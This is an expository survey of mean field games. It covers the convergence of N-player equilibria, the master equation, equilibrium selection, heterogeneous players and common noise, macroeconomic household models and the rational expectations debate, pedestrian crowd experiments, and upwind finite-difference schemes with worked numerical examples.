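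*On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria* (Lacker, 2018) cites a game that has exactly one equilibrium of each type. These equilibria have different strategies but the same limit. If the interaction between players is not continuous enough, the limits can differ too.

### Open-loop equilibria and random crowds

Markus Fischer and Daniel Lacker solved the open-loop problem without assuming that the mean field equilibrium is unique. They showed that the random paths of the empirical measures stay within a compact set and then identified the limits of convergent subsequences.

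The limit can be random even though the players' noises are independent. In the two-state game with T = 2 and a balanced start, for example, the crowd might end at M = 0.866 or M = −0.866, each with probability ½. Lacker calls the suitable concept a *weak* mean field equilibrium. The path of distributions is random, each player responds optimally to the path observed up to that time, and the distribution at time t is the law of a player's state given that history. An equilibrium with a deterministic path, the kind used so far, is called *strong*.

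Some weak equilibria cannot be produced by choosing a strong equilibrium at random. For example, a crowd might stay put for a while and then go left or right with equal probability. Players who cannot foresee the direction wait at a position that suits both. In a strong equilibrium, players know the crowd's whole path in advance, so they would set off at once.

Lacker's theorem covers games with bounded, sufficiently continuous costs and drifts that satisfy a convexity condition. As the number of players grows, any limit of approximate open-loop equilibria is a weak mean field equilibrium. Conversely, each weak mean field equilibrium is the limit of some sequence of such approximate equilibria. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

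Recent papers obtain rates under stronger assumptions. *Quantitative convergence rates for extended mean field games with volatility control* (2026) bounds the squared distance between the equilibrium controls in the finite-player game and its limit, when players interact through both their states and controls and choose the strength of their noise. In *Distributed Equilibria for N-Player Differential Games with Interaction through Controls* (2026), players may use only their own state, so they cannot react to one another. The mean squared error in both paths and controls is at most a constant times the Fournier–Guillin rate for squared distances. For starting distributions without heavy tails, this rate is N^(−1/2) below dimension four and N^(−2/d) above it.

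### The master equation

The first general convergence proof for closed-loop equilibria used an equation for a player's value as a function of the population's distribution. The function u(t, x) in the MFG system gives the value for only one path of distributions. The equation is instead for U(t, x, m), the value of a player at x when the population has distribution m at time t and everyone plays the mean field equilibrium from then on. Solving the MFG system from t to T with starting distribution m gives U(t, x, m) as the value at x at time t. This definition assumes that the equilibrium is unique.

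To find the equation for U, follow it along an equilibrium, where u(t, x) = U(t, x, mₜ). The value changes with time directly and also because the crowd moves. Let D_mU(t, x, m, y) be the rate at which the value of a player at x changes as players at y shift their position. Players at y drift at velocity −D_pH and spread out because of noise. Inserting both effects into the HJB equation gives the *master equation*,

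−∂ₜU − νΔₓU + H(x, DₓU) − ν∫ div_y D_mU m(dy) + ∫ D_mU · D_pH(y, DₓU(t, y, m)) m(dy) = F(x, m),

with U(T, x, m) = G(x, m). It is one equation, but m ranges over all distributions, so its domain has infinitely many dimensions. In return, −DₓU(t, x, m) tells a player what to do against any crowd, including one that has strayed from the predicted path.

The exact game has N value functions vⁱ(t, x₁, …, x_N), which solve the *Nash system*,

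−∂ₜvⁱ − ν Σⱼ Δ_{xⱼ}vⁱ + H(xᵢ, D_{xᵢ}vⁱ) + Σ_{j≠i} D_pH(xⱼ, D_{xⱼ}vʲ) · D_{xⱼ}vⁱ = F(xᵢ, mⁱ),

where mⁱ is the empirical measure of everyone except player i. The last sum on the left contains the effect of the other players' movements on player i.

Cardaliaguet and colleagues insert U(t, xᵢ, mⁱ) as a trial solution. If another player moves a little, mⁱ changes by an amount of order 1/N, so

D_{xⱼ}U(t, xᵢ, mⁱ) = D_mU(t, xᵢ, mⁱ, xⱼ)/(N − 1).

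Summing over the N − 1 other players turns these terms into averages over mⁱ, which are the two integrals in the master equation. The sum still differs from the master equation because second derivatives produce additional terms of size 1/N², which add up to order 1/N. Also, player j responds to the crowd without player j, whereas in the master equation everyone responds to mⁱ, and these two crowds differ by order 1/N.

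An example makes the discrepancy explicit. Let effort cost α²/2, let F = 0 and G = x·mean(m), so that players want to end up on the opposite side of zero from the crowd. With τ = T − t, k = 1/(1 + τ) and M the mean of m, the master equation has the solution

U = kMx − τk²M²/2.

If Mᵢ is the mean of the other players' positions, the left-hand side of the Nash system, which should be zero here, comes to

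k²[ ντ + (xᵢ − τkMᵢ)(xᵢ − Mᵢ) ]/(N − 1).

For τ = 1, ν = ½, xᵢ = 1 and Mᵢ = 0, this is 0.375/(N − 1), or about 0.004 with a hundred other players. If players want to be on the same side as the crowd (G = −x·mean(m)), k is −1/(1 − τ), which becomes infinite at τ = 1. This is the game from the previous section that has no equilibrium at T = 1.

An almost-solution of the Nash system is close to the true solution, provided that errors do not accumulate. Cardaliaguet and colleagues prove that for every configuration of the players

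(1/N) Σᵢ |vⁱ(t, x₁, …, x_N) − U(t, xᵢ, mᴺ)| ≤ C/N.

If the starting positions are independent draws from m₀, the expected largest gap between a player's equilibrium path and the corresponding mean field path is at most CN^(−1/(d+8)). The constants do not depend on N. The bound on the paths gets worse with the dimension because it compares the players' actual distribution with the mean field distribution, and so includes the sampling error. The bound on the values does not get worse with the dimension, because it evaluates U at the players' actual positions.

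The theorem assumes a periodic state space and smooth costs F and G that satisfy the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition. Monotonicity is used only to show that U is smooth, and a short time horizon can replace it. Once U is known to be smooth, the convergence proof needs neither monotonicity nor a short horizon. The smoothness of U also explains why the reactions of other players vanish, because it makes player i's value depend on each other player's position only to order 1/N.

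### Closed-loop equilibria without uniqueness

If the mean field game has several equilibria, U is ambiguous and the master equation has no smooth solution to insert. Lacker's 2018 theorem does not use this equation. For any sequence of closed-loop ε-Nash equilibria with ε going to zero as N grows, the paths of the empirical measures have convergent subsequences, and all their limits are weak mean field equilibria. The theorem assumes that the costs and drift are bounded and continuous, the set of actions is compact and convex, and the costs satisfy a convexity condition.

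The main difficulty is that a single player may be influential, for example because all the others follow that player. The proof shows that, on average, not too many players can be influential at once. This is plausible because if a random quantity depends on N independent noises, the squares of its correlations with them sum to at most one. The average position of the crowd can therefore have a correlation of 0.1 or more with at most a hundred players' noises, however large N is. Most players are negligible, and since the game is symmetric, it is enough to check optimality on average.

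The theorem also covers strategies that depend on the whole history, including the threats of punishment used in the folk theorem. With bounded drifts and independent noise, the population can't respond strongly to every player, so such threats can't deter all of them from deviating.

If the Lasry–Lions condition holds, costs are strictly convex in state and action, and the drift is linear in both, then there is only one weak equilibrium, it is strong, and every sequence of closed-loop equilibria converges to it. Conversely, Lacker proves that each strong mean field equilibrium is the limit of approximate closed-loop equilibria if the drift's dependence on the crowd is Lipschitz. It is not known whether this also holds for all weak equilibria, unlike in the open-loop case. *Closed-loop convergence for mean field games with common noise* (2021) treats the closed-loop problem when shocks hit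 all players at once.

### Which equilibrium do finite games select?

When there are several mean field equilibria, each one provides an ε-Nash equilibrium of the N-player game for large N, but the exact equilibria of that game may approach only some of them as N grows. In the two-state game of Cecchin and colleagues, for example, they approach only the one in which the initial majority remains the majority.

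The selected equilibrium minimises a *potential*, a function whose stationary points are the equilibria of the mean field game. Here the potential is the average effort cost minus M²/2, which equals the players' average cost plus M²/2. With T = 2 and 75% of the players starting in state 1, the potential is −0.335 at the selected equilibrium, 0.035 at the equilibrium with M = −0.174 and −0.019 at the one with M = −0.766.

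Selection also shows how the master equation loses its smooth solution. If the initial majority keeps its lead, then at T = 2 the advantage of starting in state 1 jumps from −0.634 to 0.634 as the share of players there rises past one half. When the population is evenly split, a few players can therefore determine which state keeps the majority.

François Delarue and Rinel Foguen Tchuendom proved a selection result for open-loop equilibria of one-dimensional linear-quadratic games. Cecchin and Dianetti (2026) extend it to several dimensions in *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games*, with costs that are quadratic except for a general function of the average position. Averaging the players' optimality conditions gives the optimality conditions for a control problem in which one controller steers the average. The cost in this problem differs from the potential by a term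 of order 1/N, and the noise shrinks like N^(−1/2). In the limit, the average must follow a minimiser of the potential. For almost every initial average there is only one minimiser, and the equilibria converge to it.

Cecchin and Dianetti remark that their method also works when the interaction cost is the player's position times a function of the average. In that case we can write down the distribution of the outcome. For example, let effort cost α²/2, let T = 1 and ν = ½, and let each player's terminal cost be −2·X_T·tanh(M), where M is the final average. Players want to be on the same side as the crowd, but this incentive levels off as |M| grows. If everyone starts at 0, the mean field equilibria satisfy M = 2·tanh(M), so M is 0 or about ±1.915.

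With N players, the Hopf–Cole transform solves the problem of steering the average, and M has a probability density proportional to

exp( −N·Φ(M) − R(M) ), where Φ(M) = M²/2 − 2·log cosh(M).

The correction R does not depend on N. The potential Φ is 0 at M = 0 and −0.653 at M = ±1.915. With ten players, the density at ±1.915 is already about 2,200 times the density at 0. As N grows, the probability that the crowd ends near each outer equilibrium approaches ½, and the probability that it ends near the middle one approaches 0. If everyone starts at 0.1 instead, the odds of ending on the positive side are nearly 50 to 1 with ten players, and that outcome is almost certain with a hundred.

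The selected equilibrium need not be good for the players. Suppose we add M² to everyone's final cost. A single player can change M only by an amount of order 1/N, so this hardly changes anyone's incentives, and in the formula it only adds M² to R. Each player's cost is then 1.83 at the outer equilibria and 0 at the middle one, but large populations still end up at the outer ones.

Cecchin and Dianetti call it a natural conjecture that, when a mean field game has a potential, the finite games select minimisers of that potential. This has been proved only for special models such as these, and there is no comparable general conjecture for games without a potential.

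## When does the reduction to one agent and one distribution break down?

The errors described in the previous section shrink as the number of players grows. But a larger population does not help when one of the model's basic assumptions fails, and the two equations have to change. If the players differ from one another, it is enough to add more copies of the same equations. A shock that hits everybody at once makes the distribution random, so players have to keep track of it.

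### Players who differ

Suppose a road carries cars and lorries, which have different costs of speed and affect other drivers differently. Each type has its own value function and density, and the costs can depend on both densities. With K types, there are K HJB equations and K Fokker–Planck equations, and optimality and consistency must hold for each type.

In the limit, a game whose players have different types is still an ordinary mean field game. As *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* points out, one can treat the type as a part of the player's state that never changes. This is inexact for finitely many players, because drawing types at random does not produce a fixed number of players of each type.

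Players may also differ in whom they interact with. In a *graphon game*, every player has a label θ between 0 and 1, and a function W(θ, θ′), the graphon, gives the strength of the link between two labels. It is the limit of a network's table of links as the network grows. Instead of the whole population, player θ faces the weighted crowd

∫ W(θ, θ′) 𝓛(X^θ′) dθ′,

whose total mass can be less than one. Each label has its own best response and its own distribution, so the single pair of equations becomes a continuum of pairs.

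In the fishing game, suppose a boat loses catch only to the boats it shares waters with, so that its cost is a²/2 + a·∫ W(θ, θ′) a(θ′) dθ′ − a. If W = θθ′, boats with high labels meet many others. The best response is a(θ) = 1 − sθ, where s is the integral of θ′a(θ′). Substituting the best response into this integral gives s = ½ − s/3, so s = 3/8. The most isolated boat (θ = 0) fishes for 1 and the best connected one (θ = 1) for 0.625. With W = 1 everywhere, all boats fish for ½, as before.

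This limit requires a dense network, in which each player's number of neighbours grows in proportion to N. If every boat has four neighbours whatever the fleet's size, the average of the neighbours' states has half the standard deviation of a single boat's state, and adding boats elsewhere does not reduce it. If each pair of players is linked at random with the same probability, the graphon is constant and the limit is an ordinary mean field game.

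### Shocks that hit everyone

Common noise is a second Brownian motion W that is the same for all players:

dXₜ = αₜ dt + √(2ν) dBₜ + √(2β) dWₜ.

If a wave pushes every boat a metre to the left, the whole distribution moves a metre to the left. Consistency therefore requires mₜ to be the distribution of the representative agent's state given the path of W up to time t. The two equations become

dm = [ (ν + β)Δm + div( m D_pH(x, Du) ) ] dt − √(2β) Dm·dW,

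du = [ −(ν + β)Δu + H(x, Du) − F(x, m) − √(2β) div v ] dt + v·dW,

with the same end conditions. There is now a third unknown, v(t, x), which measures how much the value at x responds to a shock. It plays the same part as Z in the forward-backward stochastic equations and keeps u from depending on shocks that have not happened yet. The term with div v appears because a shock moves the player and the value function at the same time.

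In the earlier game with terminal cost x·M_T, players want to end up on the opposite side of zero from the crowd's average M. With T = 1, M₀ = 1 and no common noise, everyone moves at velocity −½ throughout, and the average ends at ½.

With common noise, the best velocity at time t is minus the expected value of M_T given the shocks so far. In equilibrium this expectation is Mₜ/(2 − t), so players have to observe the current average. For β = ½, M_T still has mean ½, but its standard deviation is 0.71 however many players there are. A player who ignores the shocks and keeps moving at −½ has an average cost 0.097 higher than one who uses the equilibrium velocity.

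A single number is enough here only because the cost depends on the average alone and all players have the same best velocity. In general, players need to know the entire distribution, so their strategy has to come from the master equation.

### One player who matters

A central bank or a dominant firm can affect the whole population by itself. The small players' motion and costs then depend on the state X⁰ of this *major player*, which has its own noise W⁰. As with common noise, mₜ is random, because it is the law of a small player's state given the path of W⁰.

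The equilibrium now has two optimality conditions. Write J(φ′; φ, φ⁰) for the cost of a small player who uses φ′ while the others use φ and the major player uses φ⁰, and J⁰(φ⁰; φ) for the major player's cost. Then φ̂ and φ̂⁰ form a Nash equilibrium if

J(φ̂; φ̂, φ̂⁰) ≤ J(φ′; φ̂, φ̂⁰) for every φ′,

J⁰(φ̂⁰; φ̂) ≤ J⁰(φ′; φ̂) for every φ′.

The lower condition fixes the crowd's strategy rather than its path. If that strategy depends on X⁰, the major player must account for how its own choices change the crowd's actions.

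In a *Stackelberg* equilibrium, the major player commits to a strategy first, and the small players then reach an equilibrium among themselves. The major player chooses the strategy that leads to its lowest cost after the small players respond. If the small players have several equilibria, the definition must specify whether the major player assumes the best or the worst of them for itself.

Suppose a large company joins the original fishing game, and an hour at sea now brings in 1 − ā − A, where A is the company's effort. The company pays A²/2 for this effort and knows that its own fishing lowers the hourly catch.

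| | All choose at once | Company commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Company's effort | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Each small boat's effort | 0.4 | 0.375 |
| Company's profit | 0.06 | 0.0625 |
| Each small boat's profit | 0.08 | 0.070 |

By committing first, the company makes the small boats cut back.

Games over time are harder because the outcome also depends on what each side can observe. Open-loop and closed-loop strategies usually lead to the same equilibrium in a standard mean field game but can lead to different ones when there is a major player. According to the *Overview*, nobody had a numerical method for general continuous-time games of this type as of 2025.

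### Households, wages and interest rates

Common noise has caused the most trouble in macroeconomics. The starting point is the model of Bewley and Aiyagari, which Achdou, Han, Lasry, Lions and Moll put into continuous time. Moll and Ryzhik (2025) present this model as a mean field game in *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*.

A household has wealth x and an income level y, which fluctuates at random. It earns interest at the rate r and a wage w per unit of y, and it chooses its consumption c:

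dx = (rx + wy − c) dt, dy = μ(y) dt + √(2ν) dB.

Households can't borrow, so x ≥ 0. They maximise the expected value of c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) over time, discounted at the rate ρ. The parameter γ > 0 determines how much they dislike swings in consumption. In a stationary equilibrium, the value function solves

ρu = max_c [ c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) + (rx + wy − c) ∂ₓu ] + μ(y) ∂_y u + ν ∂²_y u.

The best consumption satisfies c^(−γ) = ∂ₓu: the last unit spent is worth as much as the last unit saved. With saving s = rx + wy − c, the density solves

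0 = −∂ₓ(s m) − ∂_y(μ m) + ν ∂²_y m.

The noise acts only on income, so nothing spreads households out along the wealth axis, and those who run out of savings can collect at exactly zero wealth.

If firms produce √(KL) from average wealth K and average labour L, and pay capital and labour what the last unit of each produces, then

r = ½√(L/K) and w = ½√(K/L).

With L = 1, firms want to use K = 1/(4r²) units of capital at the interest rate r. If incomes were certain, households would hold their wealth constant only at r = ρ, which gives K = 100 when ρ = 0.05. Uncertain incomes make households save as a precaution, which raises K and lowers r. If r falls to 0.04, for example, K is 156 and the wage rises from 5 to 6.25. Equilibrium is the interest rate at which households' total savings equal the capital firms want to use.

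When productivity fluctuates, output becomes e^Z√(KL), where Z follows a random process that is the same for everyone. Z does not directly change any household's wealth, so the Fokker–Planck equation for m has no dW term. But Z changes wages, interest and consumption, so the path of m depends on the random path of Z. To forecast interest rates, households must forecast K, and the current K is not enough to do that.

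Suppose every household wants to reduce its wealth by 1 in a recession. If they all have 5, the average falls to 4. If half have 10 and half have nothing, those with nothing can't reduce their wealth, and the average falls from 5 to 4.5. The two economies have the same interest rate and wage today, but different ones tomorrow. Today's prices therefore do not determine the probabilities of tomorrow's, and a household that wants to forecast correctly needs the entire distribution as an input to its value function. In a typical computation, the distribution is a histogram with perhaps 100,000 entries.

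### Replacing the distribution with its average

In 1998, Per Krusell and Anthony Smith proposed that households track the average K alone. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Guess a rule that predicts next period's average wealth K′ from K, with different coefficients for good and bad times. Solve the household's problem with four state variables: wealth, income, K and productivity.
2. Simulate a large population that behaves accordingly, and fit the rule to the simulated values of K.

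The steps repeat until the fitted rule agrees with the guessed one. Krusell and Smith found

log K′ = 0.095 + 0.962·log K in good times,

log K′ = 0.085 + 0.965·log K in bad times.

The rule fit almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999998 in both cases and a standard error of 0.0028% in good times. These figures measure errors one quarter ahead, and errors can accumulate. But if the rule missed by 0.0028% in the same direction every quarter, the total error would level off at about 0.0028%/(1 − 0.962) ≈ 0.07%.

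The average is sufficient when saving is a linear function of wealth, because moving wealth between households then leaves total savings unchanged. In Krusell and Smith's model, saving is very nearly linear except among the poorest households, who own too little of the capital to affect the total. The example with wealth of 10 and 0 differs so much because half of the population is at the limit.

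The method works less well when prices do not follow directly from the average. In a model by Mark Huggett, households lend only to one another. Every loan is somebody else's debt, so average wealth is always zero and contains no information. The interest rate that makes lending equal borrowing has to be found anew each period. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* that a project to compare solution methods set two benchmark problems, the Krusell–Smith model and Huggett's model with aggregate shocks. No team solved the second, and the organisers dropped it.

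### Can people forecast a distribution?

In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, the economist Benjamin Moll (2025) argues that the difficulty lies in what the model assumes about people. In his example, someone considering a mortgage cares only about future interest rates. But under *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the probabilities the model generates, they would forecast those rates by forecasting how everyone's wealth will be distributed, which requires knowing how everyone else will save. Moll argues that if researchers with large computers can barely solve this problem, households are not solving it either.

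The criticism is strongest for models with common noise. Without common noise, the distribution follows one known path, so households need to know only a list of future prices, which is still a lot but much less than a function of 100,000 variables. Moll also rejects the Krusell–Smith method as a description of behaviour, because there is no evidence that people forecast average wealth to forecast interest rates. He finds a version in which households forecast prices directly more plausible.

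Beliefs can depart from rational expectations in many ways, so Moll requires any replacement to make the household's problem easier to compute, agree with evidence on what people expect, and let beliefs respond when the economy changes. The last requirement comes from Robert Lucas's objection that older models, with their fixed forecasting rules, could not show how people would react to a new policy. The first rules out several popular theories of biased beliefs, because they require calculating the rational forecast before distorting it.

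Moll and Ryzhik formulate such a game mathematically. At each time t, players hold a belief about the crowd's future path. They solve the HJB equation backward from T to t under this belief, act on the solution for an instant, and then revise the belief. The actual crowd moves according to these actions. Economists call this a *temporary equilibrium*. Because the beliefs do not have to match the crowd's actual future, one can compute it forward in time, solving a separate backward problem at each step.

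Suppose that players in the game with terminal cost x·M_T always believe the average will stay where it is. Without common noise, they move at velocity −Mₜ, and the average falls from 1 to e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 instead of ½. They overreact because they overlook that the others are moving too. Each player's total cost is 0.051 higher than with the best response to the crowd's actual path. Moll suggests judging beliefs by this kind of loss, so that large mistakes are acceptable only where they raise a player's cost little.

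Players can also learn. Suppose they play the game every day. On the first day they expect a final average of 1, so they all move at velocity −1 and the average ends at 0. On the second day they expect 0, so nobody moves and the average ends at 1. If they expect the mean of past outcomes, ½, on the third day, the average ends at ½ and the forecast is correct from then on. In realistic models such learning can be slow, and it may never settle if the economy keeps changing. If people use a simplified forecasting rule, learning can lead at best to a *restricted perceptions equilibrium*, in which the rule is consistent with the data people look at but is not the best possible forecast.

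Another approach takes beliefs from surveys. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) puts average survey expectations into a heterogeneous-agent model. It uses averages because the survey data do not show how beliefs vary with household characteristics such as wealth. This is a serious gap, since surveys consistently find that people's expectations differ. Surveys also record expectations under current policy, so economists would have to run another survey or ask hypothetical questions to study a new policy.

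Defenders of rational expectations like that people's beliefs follow from the model, so the researcher cannot adjust them to fit the data. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) reduces the computation while trying to keep this discipline. Households see a learned summary of the wealth distribution that is at least 25 times smaller than the original, but the method tests their behaviour against the exact conditions for the full distribution. Moll's psychological objection still applies, because households have to behave almost as if they knew everything.

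Yang and colleagues, who include Moll, let households respond only to current prices and solve for a restricted perceptions equilibrium. In the Krusell–Smith model, the economy then behaves almost exactly as it does under rational expectations, and letting households remember past prices makes little difference. The unrealistic assumption of rational expectations therefore seems harmless in this model. They do not claim that their method describes how people learn. Moll's main hope is for models of financial crises, where economies can jump between good and bad states and beliefs may matter much more, but the case for these models remains speculative.

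### Walking through a standing crowd

Pedestrians face an easier forecasting problem, and experiments can test whether they look ahead at all. Bonnemain, Butano and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrians in static crowds are not grains, but game players*, used data from controlled experiments in which a cylinder moved through a standing crowd with an average density of about 2.5 people per square metre. The data were the crowd's density around the cylinder and people's velocities, smoothed over about 20 centimetres and averaged over time in a frame moving with the cylinder.

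The crowd thinned out both in front of the cylinder and behind it, and became denser at the sides. People mostly stepped aside instead of walking away from the cylinder. Bonnemain and colleagues compared this pattern with four models:

- In a simulation of vibrated discs, the cylinder pushes the discs forward and they pile up in front of it.
- The *social-force* model, which commercial software uses, treats people as particles that repel one another. It produces similar mechanical features.
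- In a *time-to-collision* model, people avoid the next collision they expect if everyone keeps their current velocity. An empty tunnel opens ahead of the cylinder, as in the experiments, but people mostly walk away from it instead of stepping aside.
- The mean field game reproduces the gaps in front and behind, the dense sides and the sideways steps.

Each player has an effort cost of μ|α|²/2, a crowding cost proportional to the local density, and a prohibitive cost for being inside the cylinder. Suppose μ = 1 and the cylinder moves at 1 metre per second. Walking ahead of it costs ½ per second for as long as it follows. Stepping 0.4 metres aside in one second and back in another costs 0.16 in total, plus a brief increase in the crowding cost. A player who considers the whole episode steps aside, while one who looks only at the next collision has no reason to enter a denser area.

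Bonnemain and colleagues solve the game for a cylinder that has been moving long enough that the pattern around it no longer changes. Up to scale, the pattern depends on two ratios: the speed at which people tend to move divided by the cylinder's speed, and the distance over which the density recovers from a disturbance divided by the cylinder's radius. The match is best when both ratios are small. If people move easily, the model instead predicts that they circulate around the cylinder to avoid crowded spots.

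The comparison is limited because the authors chose the two ratios to fit the experiments and judged the agreement from maps of density and velocity, without a numerical measure of error. They also acknowledge that another collision-avoidance model or other parameters might do better than those they tested. The failure of the particle models is more informative because these models get the direction of movement wrong.

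The same equations can model boarding a metro carriage if the terminal cost is lower inside than on the platform. Players near the doors squeeze in before the doors close, and others stay behind because the carriage is too full, although the model has no explicit rule for waiting. The only evidence here is that the result resembles a photograph of a platform in Lyon.

None of this shows that pedestrians have the exact foresight the theory assumes. They only need to expect that the cylinder will keep going straight and that there will be room behind it, which is much less than a household would have to know about the distribution of wealth. A follow-up, *Discounted Mean-Field Game model of a dense static crowd with variable information* (2023), adds discounting, so later costs count less, and varies what people know about the intruder.

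The number of people involved is also small. If the cylinder is 0.74 metres wide, as in the simulation with discs, it covers 0.43 square metres, about the space one person takes up. The smooth density in the equations therefore describes an average over many positions of the cylinder, not the crowd at any single moment. Bonnemain and colleagues expect mean field games to struggle with problems in which individual bodies matter.

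## Why are the coupled equations hard to compute, and how are they put on a grid?

Most applications of mean field games approximate u and m by their values at finitely many points and times. For players in a unit square with horizon T = 1, a grid of 200 by 200 points and 100 time steps has spacing h = 0.005 and time step Δt = 0.01. The two functions together then have 2 × 40,000 × 100 = 8 million unknown values.

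The MFG system has conditions at both ends of the time interval, so all 100 time steps depend on one another and a computer cannot solve them in a single pass. *Numerical Methods for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Type Control* (Laurière, 2021) treats this as the central difficulty. In linear-quadratic games, the equations for the average position and the players' response to it form one linear system, which a computer can solve directly. Other games lead to nonlinear systems, which solvers handle either by alternating between the two equations (Picard iteration) or by applying Newton's method to all 8 million unknowns at once.

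The number of unknowns also grows with the dimension d of a player's state. At the same resolution, a game has 40,000 unknowns when d = 1, 1.6 billion when d = 3, and 320 billion when d = 4. Storing those 320 billion takes 2.6 terabytes. Achdou, Camilli and Capuzzo-Dolcetta (2012), in *Mean field games: convergence of a finite difference method*, consider finite difference methods too computationally demanding in practice when d is 4 or more.

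Newton's method needs a matrix that records how each equation depends on each unknown. If the crowd cost depends only on the density at the player's own position, each equation contains about ten unknowns and nearly all entries are zero. If the cost is nonlocal and depends on the average density within a distance of 0.1, each HJB equation contains the density at about 1,250 points. If it depends on the density across the whole square, each HJB equation contains the density at 40,000 points, and these entries alone take 1.3 terabytes. Solving the two equations in turn avoids this matrix, because the density is then a known input to the HJB equation. Games in which players react to one another's speeds, like the model of crowded trading, are also nonlocal. *Mean Field Games of Controls* (2020) states that such games have no underlying optimisation problem that could replace the two equations.

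### Kinks, spikes and negative densities

When the viscosity ν is small, the value function and the density are hard to represent on a grid. Suppose a player on a line has a running cost of ½ per unit of time, plus a cost for effort, until they reach one of two exits. If x is the player's position measured from the midpoint between the exits, the slope of the value function is −tanh(x/(2ν)). For ν = 0.001, the slope falls from 0.96 at x = −0.004 to −0.96 at x = 0.004, a distance of less than two grid cells. The density can also be concentrated in a small area. If players return to a target at a speed equal to their distance from it, their density settles into a normal distribution with variance ν in each direction. In the square, with ν = 0.001, its peak is 159 times the average density.

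The density must also stay non-negative and keep a total mass of 1, but a central difference, which compares the flows at the two neighbouring points, can make it negative. Suppose the whole crowd stands at one grid point and walks to the right without noise. The central difference initially leaves the density at that point unchanged, adds density to the point ahead, and subtracts the same amount from the empty point behind, where the density becomes negative. Noise prevents this only if the grid spacing h is at most 2ν divided by the walking speed. For ν = 0.001 and speed 1, that requires 500 points along each axis. A negative density makes a cost such as log m undefined. It also invalidates the uniqueness proof, which multiplies a square by the density and needs the product to be non-negative.

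### One-sided differences

In 2010 Yves Achdou and Italo Capuzzo-Dolcetta proposed a finite-difference scheme that avoids negative densities, and Laurière and Shi still build on it. Achdou and Laurière (2020), in *Mean Field Games and Applications*, present it in one dimension. Let Uᵢⁿ and Mᵢⁿ approximate u and m at the position xᵢ = ih and the time tₙ = nΔt. Each point has two slopes, one toward its right neighbour and one toward its left:

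p₁ = (Uᵢ₊₁ⁿ − Uᵢⁿ)/h and p₂ = (Uᵢⁿ − Uᵢ₋₁ⁿ)/h.

A *numerical Hamiltonian* H̃(p₁, p₂) takes the place of H(p). For H = p²/2, the *upwind* choice is

H̃(p₁, p₂) = ½ min(p₁, 0)² + ½ max(p₂, 0)².

If the value falls toward the right, p₁ is negative and the player walks right at speed a = −min(p₁, 0). If it falls toward the left, p₂ is positive and the player walks left at speed b = max(p₂, 0). A slope that leads uphill has no effect. The discrete HJB equation is

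(Uᵢⁿ − Uᵢⁿ⁺¹)/Δt − ν(Uᵢ₊₁ⁿ − 2Uᵢⁿ + Uᵢ₋₁ⁿ)/h² + H̃(p₁, p₂) = F(xᵢ, Mᵢⁿ⁺¹),

and Uᵢ at the final time is G.

The scheme is *implicit*, meaning that it computes the noise term and the slopes from the unknown values at tₙ instead of the values already computed at tₙ₊₁. Each time step therefore requires solving a nonlinear system, but only accuracy limits the step's length. An explicit scheme in the square would need Δt ≤ h²/(4ν) even without any walking, which means at least 16,000 steps for ν = 0.1.

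The numerical Hamiltonian H̃ must be *monotone*, meaning that it never increases with p₁ and never decreases with p₂. Raising U at a neighbouring point then never lowers U at the point itself. The true value function behaves the same way, because the minimum cost from a point does not fall when the minimum cost from nearby points rises. H̃ must also be convex and differentiable, and it must equal H when the two slopes are equal. These monotone schemes converge to the correct solution of an HJB equation even where that solution has kinks.

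### A population equation from the transpose

Achdou and Capuzzo-Dolcetta did not discretise the Fokker–Planck equation separately. They changed U by a small amount in the discrete HJB equation, kept the proportional terms, and transposed the resulting matrix. With the upwind speeds a and b this gives

(Mᵢⁿ⁺¹ − Mᵢⁿ)/Δt = ν(Mᵢ₊₁ − 2Mᵢ + Mᵢ₋₁)/h² + ( aᵢ₋₁Mᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ₊₁Mᵢ₊₁ − (aᵢ + bᵢ)Mᵢ )/h.

All densities on the right are taken at tₙ₊₁, and the speeds come from Uⁿ. Each grid point gains the players who arrive from its two neighbours and loses those who leave. The starting value Mᵢ⁰ is the average of m₀ over a cell of width h around xᵢ.

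Apart from the time steps, the two discrete equations describe a game in which players hop between grid points. They hop right at the rate ν/h² + a/h and left at the rate ν/h² + b/h, and their effort adds (a² + b²)/2 per unit time to the total that each player minimizes.

### One update on three grid points

A corridor has three grid points spaced 1 apart, with walls at the ends, so differences across the walls drop out. The final cost is 2.2 at each end and 0 in the middle, the crowd cost equals the density, and ν = 0.1. The game has a single time step of length 1. The crowd starts with densities of 0.36, 0.28 and 0.36.

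Suppose that players expect the crowd to stay as it is. By symmetry both ends have the same value U_end. The gap s = U_end − U_mid is also the speed at which players at the ends walk inward, while those in the middle have no reason to walk. The discrete HJB equations are

U_end − 2.2 + 0.1s + s²/2 = 0.36,

U_mid − 0.2s = 0.28.

Subtracting them gives s²/2 + 1.3s = 2.28, so s = 1.2, U_end = 1.72 and U_mid = 0.52.

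Players now leave each end at the rate 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.3, and noise moves players out of the middle at the rate 0.1 in each direction. The new densities satisfy

M_end + 1.3·M_end − 0.1·M_mid = 0.36,

M_mid + 0.2·M_mid − 2.6·M_end = 0.28.

The solution is M_end = 0.184 and M_mid = 0.632, and the total is exactly 1.

The players expected a density of 0.28 in the middle, so this is not yet an equilibrium. A second update from the new crowd gives 0.596, and further updates approach 0.6. At equilibrium s = 1, the values are 1.8, 0.8 and 1.8, and the densities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

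### What the transpose preserves

Adding a constant to U doesn't change its slopes, so each row of the linearised HJB matrix sums to zero. Each column of the transposed matrix therefore sums to zero, so any mass that leaves one grid point arrives at another. The total mass stays constant up to rounding error.

The density also stays non-negative for any time step. Suppose the new density were negative on some set of points. The outflow from this set would be a positive rate times a negative density, and the inflow from the other points would be at least zero, so the mass of the set could only have grown during the step. That mass was non-negative before the step, so it cannot be negative now.

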